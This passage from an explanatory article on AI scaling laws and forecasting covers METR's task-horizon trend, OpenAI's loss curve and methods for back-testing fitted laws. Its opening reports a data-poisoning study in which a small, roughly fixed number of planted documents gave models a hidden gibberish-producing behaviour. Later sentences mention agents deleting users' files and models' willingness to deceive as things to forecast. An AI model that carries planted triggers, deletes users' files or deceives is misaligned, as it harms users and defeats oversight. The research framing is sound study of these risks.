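The number of documents needed therefore lay between 100 and 250 at each model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiment detecting the change. A rise of that size corresponds to an exponent in model size of 0.30. Under the fixed-share rule, the number would have risen more than twentyfold. The experiment is strong evidence against that rule but weaker evidence that the number is exactly constant. With an exponent of 0.30, a trillion-parameter model would need nearly four times as many documents as the 13-billion-parameter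 one, which is still a tiny share of its training data.

The larger models were also trained on more ordinary text. Larger models might learn from fewer examples, but the extra text might dilute those examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To help separate them, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, but did not do this for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

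In the main experiments, the planted documents taught the model one harmless misbehaviour, producing gibberish. The team saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. They cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as getting around safety training, and tests on four model sizes spanning a factor of 22 can't show whether it does in either case.

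### The break in OpenAI's losses

METR's breakpoint of February 2026 is a harder case because the data are public but few. Cotra and Denain used the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. They left an internal model out of the fit, so it uses at most 13 points. A two-piece line that joins at the break has four constants: a starting level, two slopes and the breakpoint.

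The loss here is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token.

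The fitted slopes were 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 after it, but the losses did not decline steadily before the break. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the pre-break rate. According to thezvi, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. The losses are better described as an early drop, a long and nearly flat stretch, and then a steep drop, with the pre-break line averaging the first two.

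This also makes the "seven times faster" figure sensitive to small changes in the earlier slope, because the ratio divides by that slope. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, the ratio would be 4 if the earlier slope were 0.039 and 10 if it were 0.016. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives the same range as METR's estimate across different ways of fitting the trend. The difference between the two slopes, about 0.13 a year, is a better quantity to report.

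The obvious alternative to the two-piece line is a smooth curve that bends downwards, such as a parabola. With 13 points, the two-piece line's squared error would have to be smaller than the parabola's by a factor of about 1.5 for it to have the lower AICc, even with the searched breakpoint counted as only one ordinary constant. Both fits show loss falling much faster in 2026 than before, so for most purposes the choice between them matters little, unless someone wants to link the change to a particular event in February.

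Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability, including a line with a breakpoint chosen by BIC and several smooth accelerating curves. It scored the curves on data left out of the fit and checked whether removing single observations changed which curve scored best. Three measures showed a speed-up, best described by a separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several smooth curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

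Even a well-tested break may reflect a change at one developer rather than in AI generally. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, separates the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of those four measures, by company. The 2024 speed-up at the frontier came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models had a speed-up of about the same size in late 2025. Anyone who looked only at the best model on each date could mistake these for two successive accelerations of the whole field. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the two companies adopted at different times.

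OpenAI's loss data raise the same issue, and they also don't match the capability measures. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at the corresponding time in the Epoch index or in its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, such as long written reasoning, and that increasing this gain can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mostly by making better use of output while the loss was flat, and more through pretraining afterwards, so overall capability could follow a steady trend. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its research notes get less review than its reports. It would explain why the capability indices show no break, but not why the loss began to fall faster.

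gw's explanation for the fall itself is that improvements delayed for two years arrived together. The timing supports it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and that is close to METR's breakpoint. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months, which leaves room for another large training run of three to four months. gw calls it a mistake for METR to have left this explanation out of its analysis.

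Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial check on whether research became faster everywhere. If it did, Anthropic's loss should have started falling faster, much as OpenAI's did. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic, but a less clear one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. That fits with OpenAI catching up, perhaps alongside some general acceleration. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable.

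Several kinds of further data would help to decide between the explanations:

- Loss against training compute. Raschka asks for this chart. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI simply used more computing power. If they reach a lower loss with the same compute, its methods improved.
- The date of each pretraining run. Release dates can bunch together models whose development was spread out, or separate models that share a base.
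- Loss per character on a larger set of text. thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If the new method produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was.
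- The next few models. The slope should ease if OpenAI was only catching up, and stay at about 0.16 a year if research has become permanently faster. After twelve months, the steep line and the old one would differ by 0.13, more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

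## Testing a law on data it was not fitted to

Researchers can test any fitted law on unseen data, as the next few models will test the steeper slope in OpenAI's losses, but some unseen data are much easier to predict than others. From weakest to strongest, the usual tests are:

1. Random points. The researcher sets aside perhaps a fifth of the training runs at random, fits the law to the rest and predicts the missing ones.
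2. A held-out task or model family. Held and colleagues fitted a curve linking loss to accuracy on their own models, then checked it on OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which other developers had trained.
3. The largest scale. The researcher fits the law to the smaller models and predicts the biggest.
4. A dated forecast. The researcher writes down a prediction for a model before anyone has trained it.

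Random splits make a law meant for extrapolation look better than it should, because most of the held-out points have fitted points on either side, which constrain the curve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted points. The invented laboratory knew its first exponent, −0.25, to within about 0.035. That uncertainty adds about 2 per cent to the error at 8 billion parameters, twice the middle size in the table, and about 20 per cent at a trillion parameters, 250 times the middle size. A random split also can't show that a formula is wrong if its predictions differ from those of rival formulas only beyond the largest model.

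*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. The law's typical error in loss was about 5 per cent on the runs it was fitted to and about 8 per cent on models 2 to 20 times larger. The paper concludes that the law can guide training at production scale, but the largest model in the test had only 600 million parameters.

A law that predicts from both model size and amount of training text needs a separate test for each, since it may be right about one and wrong about the other. *Skaling* separately holds out the three largest model sizes, the largest amounts of text at each remaining size, and seven runs well beyond both. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses nine sets of measurements, holding out first the runs with the most compute and then those with the most data.

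Dated forecasts are the strongest test because nobody can adjust the formula to fit results that don't exist yet. A researcher who instead holds out the largest model has often seen its score already, and may have tried several formulas before settling on the one that predicted it. METR's trend in time horizons is also a dated forecast, since researchers can check it against each new model.

### Back-testing

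Waiting for new models takes time. In the meantime, a researcher can replay the past and ask how the law would have done:

1. Put the measurements in order of model size or date.
2. Fit the law to the first few. Every choice, including the choice of formula, should use only those points.
3. Predict the next point and record the percentage error.
4. Add that point to the fit and repeat until the data run out.
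5. Make the same predictions with naive rules. "No change" repeats the last measurement. "Same slope as last time" extends the line through the last two points, on the same axes as the law.
6. Compare the average errors, and check whether the law's misses all lie on one side.

In the six-point example from the section on rival formulas, each model is four times the size of the one before, so assuming the same slope as last time means multiplying the last failure rate by its ratio to the one before. For the 16-billion-parameter model, this predicts a failure rate of 12.0 × 12.0/21.0, or 6.9 per cent.

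| Model predicted (billions) | Measured (%) | Power law (%) | With an offset (%) | Same slope (%) | No change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.7 | 7.1 | – | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The power law's predictions are off by an average of 22 per cent, and those of the "same slope" rule by 10 per cent. A law that is less accurate than such a simple rule is not much use as a forecast. For the two largest models, the power law does worse even than assuming no change. All three of its predictions are too low, and underestimating a failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. This formula had a better AICc score than the one with an offset.

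The table leaves out the offset formula's first prediction because three points determine the formula's three constants exactly, and the resulting offset is below zero. The formula's other two predictions miss by 9 per cent on average, barely better than "same slope". This comparison slightly favours the formula, because the laboratory thought of adding an offset only after seeing the curve bend.

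Three forecasts are very few, and each extrapolates only four times beyond the data. A law intended for larger jumps should be back-tested on larger jumps. When fitted to the three smallest models, the power law predicts 2.4 per cent for the 256-billion-parameter model, less than half the measured rate.

Back-tests by date work the same way, but the researcher has to use the scores and model list as they stood at the time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) sorts models into four release periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. It fits each period separately to estimate the best scores developers can reach with a given pretraining budget. The estimates mostly stayed accurate in later periods, except for mathematical reasoning.

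### Forecasts of loss

The best-known success is a forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with an offset, L(C) = a·C^b + c, to models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code without using any partial results from the training run. The prediction was very close, but OpenAI shows this in a chart and doesn't give a figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders could not redo the fit.

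Marin, a project that trains language models in public, made a more open forecast. Its Delphi ladder includes 81 runs at seven compute budgets, the largest about 3.6 × 10^20 operations, according to Mlodozeniec and Frei. Marin used these runs to make a preregistered forecast of the final loss for a run of 10^23 operations. The forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's information page for one of the smaller models. Near-equal fits to the same ladder disagreed widely about the compute needed to reach a given loss, but this does not conflict with Marin's result, which concerned the loss itself.

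Researchers have also used this method outside language modelling. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of budget and model size for a particle-physics model. It then predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards, with an average error of 0.26 per cent and a maximum of 0.66 per cent.

These are carefully controlled projects, and published model families in general are harder to predict. In their meta-analysis of more than 40 families, Choshen and colleagues held out the largest models in each family and predicted their loss from the rest. The best error they typically obtained was about 4 per cent. They consider this close to the lowest error anyone should expect, because changing only the random seed can shift the loss by almost as much. Their version of "no change", which assumes that the largest model will be no better than the best smaller one, missed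 by 18 per cent on average, so a law with an error of 10 per cent still predicts better.

Choshen and colleagues also found that adding a larger model to the fit sometimes made the forecast worse, because that model had an unusual loss. Cross-validation on the smaller models did not identify that model. They recommend using at least five models, preferably of different sizes, and suggest spending money on more sizes before retraining any one size with new seeds.

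The choice of formula can matter as much as the number of models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws to the five smallest models in the Pythia family, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of larger ones on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A plain power law missed by about 22 per cent on both versions of the training data, with forecasts that were too low, as in the invented example. Adding an offset reduced the error to 6 per cent on one version and 10 per cent on the other. Five points are too few to choose between these formulas with AICc, but researchers can choose by comparing the errors on the held-out models.

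### Forecasts of task scores

Fitted laws have predicted test scores less reliably than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported predictable scaling, and checked whether each task's score was linear in a simple transformation of pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met this test. In the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

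The 39 per cent figure describes the shape of the curves, not how often forecasts succeed. A task whose score follows a clean S-curve counts as irregular here, though a researcher with enough data at the right points on the curve might predict it well.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the experimental set-up can change the trend, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to reuse a published law. To compare models trained on different text, a researcher has to measure their loss on some common text. When they measured loss on a general web corpus called C4, models trained on RedPajama, another corpus, seemed to improve faster at answering questions in conversation than models trained on C4 itself. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. They also compared results on ten tasks that two projects had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning,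 followed a clean trend in one project but rose and fell in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

Held and colleagues blame much of this on how researchers ask and score the questions. They compared three formats on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When they scored only the letter of the answer, the best accuracy was 82 per cent, but scale explained 28 per cent of the variation in loss. When they hid the options and scored the full text of the answer, scale explained 68 per cent, but the best accuracy fell to 58 per cent. When they showed the options and scored both letter and text, scale explained 61 per cent and the best accuracy was 81 per cent. They conclude that MMLU is predictable with a suitable format.

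This is a good answer for some tasks, and it agrees with the earlier work on scoring rules and apparent jumps. But the team chose its format partly because it produced smooth curves. A safety researcher who needs to know how often a deployed agent will delete a user's files can't choose what to measure that way. The researcher would have to forecast a smoother quantity and then estimate how it relates to the rate of file deletion, which adds a second fitted curve and a second source of error.

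OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability had mixed results. Before training ended, the company registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, which measures whether a model can judge if a bet was wise given the odds, smaller models had been getting worse with size. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

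Hard tests cause a further difficulty because small models score close to zero on them, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by making the test easier in measured steps, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. They fit one S-curve to all the scores, in which the input is

β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃

C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help, so on the rising part of the curve, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying training compute by a fixed factor. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

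They tried this on Delphi with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model solved 25.9 per cent of them. A hinted law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, while a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. The standard law was still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to a tenth of the compute. Across several families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

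That comparison covers only cases where some models scored zero and others did not, which is where a standard law performs worst. The forecasts also came after the large models existed. Still, the approach looks promising for dangerous skills that small models lack entirely. It would be harder to apply to a model's willingness to deceive, since there is no worked solution to reveal.

Sometimes a developer needs only to know which option will be better at scale. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, predicted how 20 mixtures of training data would rank when used to train a model with a billion parameters. Their method comes from educational testing. Each question has a difficulty z and a value d for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and a model of ability θ gives the right answer with probability

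σ(d·(θ − z))

where σ is the standard S-curve. Ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the researchers fit that line on small models and extend it. When the question values are already known, 50 well-chosen questions per test are enough to estimate a new model's ability. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) presented this in May as a large saving in cost.

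Truong and colleagues measured success by the share of pairs of mixtures that the law put in the right order, and they plot these shares without listing the values. The new method matched the best older one on three of ten tests, beat the alternatives on four and found no useful trend on the other three. They attribute those failures to questions that were too alike in difficulty. The method also needs answers from earlier models to calibrate the questions, so it can't be used on a brand-new safety test.

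### Distance and changes of recipe

Forecasts of loss have generally been more accurate than forecasts of task scores, but they can fail too, partly because the model being predicted is much larger than the models used to predict it. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, from a single smaller OPT model, taking the constants for model size from another family. The error was 15 per cent when the smaller model had 30 billion parameters, 25 per cent when it had 13 billion and 37 per cent when it had 8.7 billion.

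OpenAI's forecast covered a 10,000-fold gap in compute, and Marin's about 300-fold. Both projects trained the small models specifically to predict the large one, and kept the recipe constant or changed it with size according to fixed rules. OPT's forecasts relied on constants from models trained differently. That mismatch probably explains more of OPT's forecast error than the size of the compute gap does.

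Small changes in a training recipe can have a large effect on a model's loss. Choshen and colleagues note that the Pythia team released two versions of its 6.9-billion-parameter model, the second after fixing inconsistencies in the code, and that their losses differ by 40 per cent. A law fitted to one version could not have predicted the loss of the other.

AI developers constantly change how they train and run their models. Epoch AI points out that the speed-up it measured in capabilities came when developers were using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning and using more compute for each answer. A law fitted to earlier models would have forecast too little progress. On the one measure that showed no speed-up, models get only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have targeted those conditions.

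Safety training also changes from one release to the next, so a developer should not assume that last year's law for failure rates still applies. The developer can test this with little compute by training one or two small models with the new recipe and checking whether their failure rates match the old law. If they don't, the developer needs a new law. A match supports the old law only at small scale, so the developer still needs to check its forecast for the large model once that model exists.

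## A worked case: the doubling time of AI task length

METR's best-known law relates the release date of an AI model to the length of the tasks it can complete. METR first published the law in March 2025 and has revised the doubling time twice. Because METR releases its code and much of its data, outsiders have been able to test nearly every step of the analysis.

### From task results to a doubling time

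METR sets each model self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon refers to how long the task takes a human, and models that succeed usually finish several times faster, according to METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

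The calculation has two stages.

1. Fit a curve to each model. On a task that takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is p = 1/(1 + e^(−β·(ln h − ln t))). Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.
2. Fit a line through all the models. The line is ln h = c + g·d, where d is the release date in years. The doubling time is (ln 2)/g, so a slope g of 1.19 a year means a doubling every seven months.

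The first curve also gives the 80 per cent horizon, which is h·(1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Its curve gives an 81 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task, 66 per cent on a four-hour task and 37 per cent on a 30-hour task. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours at the time, so it could observe only part of the curve's decline.

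A model with a 50 per cent chance of success at a given task length usually passes some tasks of that length every time and fails others every time. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task therefore add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent.

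METR's data covered 26 models and 228 tasks, but the tasks came from only 79 families of similar problems. METR allows for this by giving each task in a large family less weight and by resampling whole families when it calculates confidence intervals.

The second stage has far fewer points, because each model supplies only one and METR uses only models that set a record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used 15, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Plotting only record-setters introduces a small bias. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two and the number of competing models rises from ten to forty in a year, the bias would add about a third of a doubling to that year's growth, compared with 1.7 doublings a year in even the slowest published trend.

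### Three published estimates

| Published | Tasks | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 170, mostly 8 hours or less | 7 | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 228, up to 30 hours | 4.3 | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | A new set with much longer tasks | 3.6 | 10-fold |

The first estimate covered models released since 2019. The second, which METR calls Time Horizon 1.1, covered those released since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave the third in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

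Part of the apparent acceleration depends on the starting date of the fit. *METR Time Horizons* fitted the January data from 2024 onwards and found roughly tenfold growth a year, a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which matches the November estimate. The 4.3-month doubling time came from starting a year earlier. Someone who compares the two figures without checking the starting dates may mistake a different window for faster growth.

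Signs of a faster pace had appeared well before the first revision. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 figure was based on a few months of releases.

METR also changed the task set each time, with good reason. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, so METR could not use them to measure models that passed nearly all of them. The January revision added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable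 Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones.

The new tasks could have changed the slope even if AI progress had stayed the same. Knowing how far reasonable choices can move a single horizon helps us judge how much of the acceleration the new tasks could explain.

### How far a single horizon can move

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of its own modelling choices, written by the statistician Alexander Barry. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was then the longest and therefore the most sensitive to those choices.

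| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope common to all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Common slope, public tasks left out | about 5 h 45 min |

The first row already includes a correction to METR's software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. The error raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. Removing the penalty cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

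In the second row, crediting the model with extra successes shortens its horizon, which seems paradoxical. METR's S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there worsen the fit sharply. The fitting program reduces this error by making the whole curve shallower. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to keep the curve low at the long end, it then crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the crossing point moves back to shorter tasks.

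Giving every model the same slope β reduces this problem. When METR cross-validated its methods by task family, the common slope had the lowest error, probably because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian split the data differently and also found that the common slope did better, beating METR's standard fit on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. On this evidence, about 8 hours is a better estimate than 12 for Opus 4.6.

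About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a model's horizon by no more than 10 per cent. It cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, almost entirely because of four machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed at most half of its attempts at each of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of problem, in which case four tasks out of 228 added nearly five hours to its horizon.

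The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that four fifths of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where it has no valid timing, an expert estimates the length, and four fifths of those estimates are within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 per cent of the tasks as having only an expert's estimate. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's correction for this cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

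Every horizon in the table falls within METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) quotes as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

The 80 per cent horizon is even less certain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, built a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. METR had reported an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but less than a minute for a task picked at random, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

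METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to all the tasks of each length together. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, whose 80 per cent horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. He also recalled that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

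### How far the slope can move

The doubling-time estimate is much more robust than the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through both stages of the calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

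As in Kaplan and colleagues' fit, an error changes the slope only if it is larger at one end of the line, which here means for recent models. Even then, the more horizons grow over the whole period, the smaller the error's relative effect on the slope. If horizons double every 4.3 months, they double 5.6 times in two years. METR's software mistake raised the top of the line by as much as a third of a doubling, which would change a two-year slope by about 6 per cent.

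The same arithmetic shows how large a distortion would be needed to explain the revisions. Suppose the distortion grows steadily over two years of releases. It would have to overstate the newest horizons relative to the oldest by a factor of 4.4 to make a true doubling time of 7 months look like 4.3, but only by a factor of about 2.1 to make 4.3 months look like 3.6. The highest horizon in the table for Opus 4.6 is 2.1 times the lowest, and most of the choices behind that spread hardly affect older models. Such choices could therefore explain the move from 4.3 months to 3.6, but not the move from seven months to about four.

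METR could settle the second question by running the older models on the November tasks and starting both lines at the same date. It could also release data that would test for a bias ErnestScribbler could not check. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. Recent horizons would then be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

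The original law predicted slower growth than METR later measured. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have taken them to about 7 hours by November 2026, but METR measured up to 27. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but that change would have to explain nearly a fourfold difference for the seven-month doubling time to be right. Growth since 2023 has still been roughly exponential, and METR kept that functional form with a shorter doubling time.

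Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, defended it in a January 2026 note for METR. He considered its most important results to be the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date when a straight line would reach one month of work (167 hours), which was 2030. That date now looks too late, because from 27 hours in November 2026, models would reach 167 hours in 18 months at the old pace and in less than ten months at the new one.

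Cotra's forecast shows how a single new measurement can mislead. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median prediction of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be over about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours for public models, which is close to her original median.

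### Rival curves

The data since 2023 fit an exponential trend well, but they fit other trends too. Moss fitted four trend shapes to the January data, using one statistical model for both stages. Their scores for predicting left-out results were within about six points of one another, too close to choose between them. The forecasts below are for a task horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

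| Trend in the logarithm of the horizon | Average date for 125 years | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never reached | – |

The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Each interval in the table covers only uncertainty within its own curve, so someone who saw just the first row would think a date before 2031 was very unlikely. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact.

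A METR researcher objected that the more exotic curves would probably fit badly if Moss included models back to 2019. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were even closer, at most about three points apart. The older models revealed a bend that none of the smooth curves fit well. Moss sees little reason to use them in a forecast, which seems right if the aim is to extend the recent trend. The older models are more useful as evidence that the trend has already changed pace once.

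Ge and colleagues argued for an S-curve, which eventually levels off. They fitted one to METR's 15 record-setting models and found its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, on 6 June 2025. METR had said that any such point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous one of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

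They measured fit by the mean squared error in the horizon itself, on the same models they had used to choose the constants. The error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The units must be squared minutes, since the longest horizon in the data was under three hours. The typical misses were therefore about 5 and 18 minutes.

This measure depends almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so predicting 8 adds 16 to the total before averaging. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, so a prediction 10 per cent too long adds about 260. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would count about 50 times as much as the other. METR's line was fitted to logarithms, so it was bound to do worse when errors were measured in squared minutes. The S-curve also had three constants, while METR's line had two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that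 the comparison is unfair for these reasons.

Horizons measured since then are a better test. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the record as 1 hour 32 minutes, for o3, shortly before June 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes, for Grok 4, shortly after. The ceiling was therefore between about three and four hours.

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before Ge and colleagues posted their paper. That was weak evidence against the ceiling, because the interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. The result for Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence, because even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November 2026 the longest horizon was about seven times the ceiling.

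Ge and colleagues had a second model, which includes a mechanism. It multiplies an S-curve for an AI system's basic abilities by another for its reasoning. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the product growing, so a series of S-curves can resemble an exponential for a long time. They put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026 and then flattened. Even the seven-month trend, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would have reached only about 9 hours by November, a third of what METR measured.

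Growth could still slow eventually, since these failures are evidence against only two particular curves. METR has a sound reason for not fitting an S-curve. Before the bend, an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, years of good exponential fits would not show that there is no ceiling.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned an earlier step, how METR converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to the data. The curve was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,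 although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

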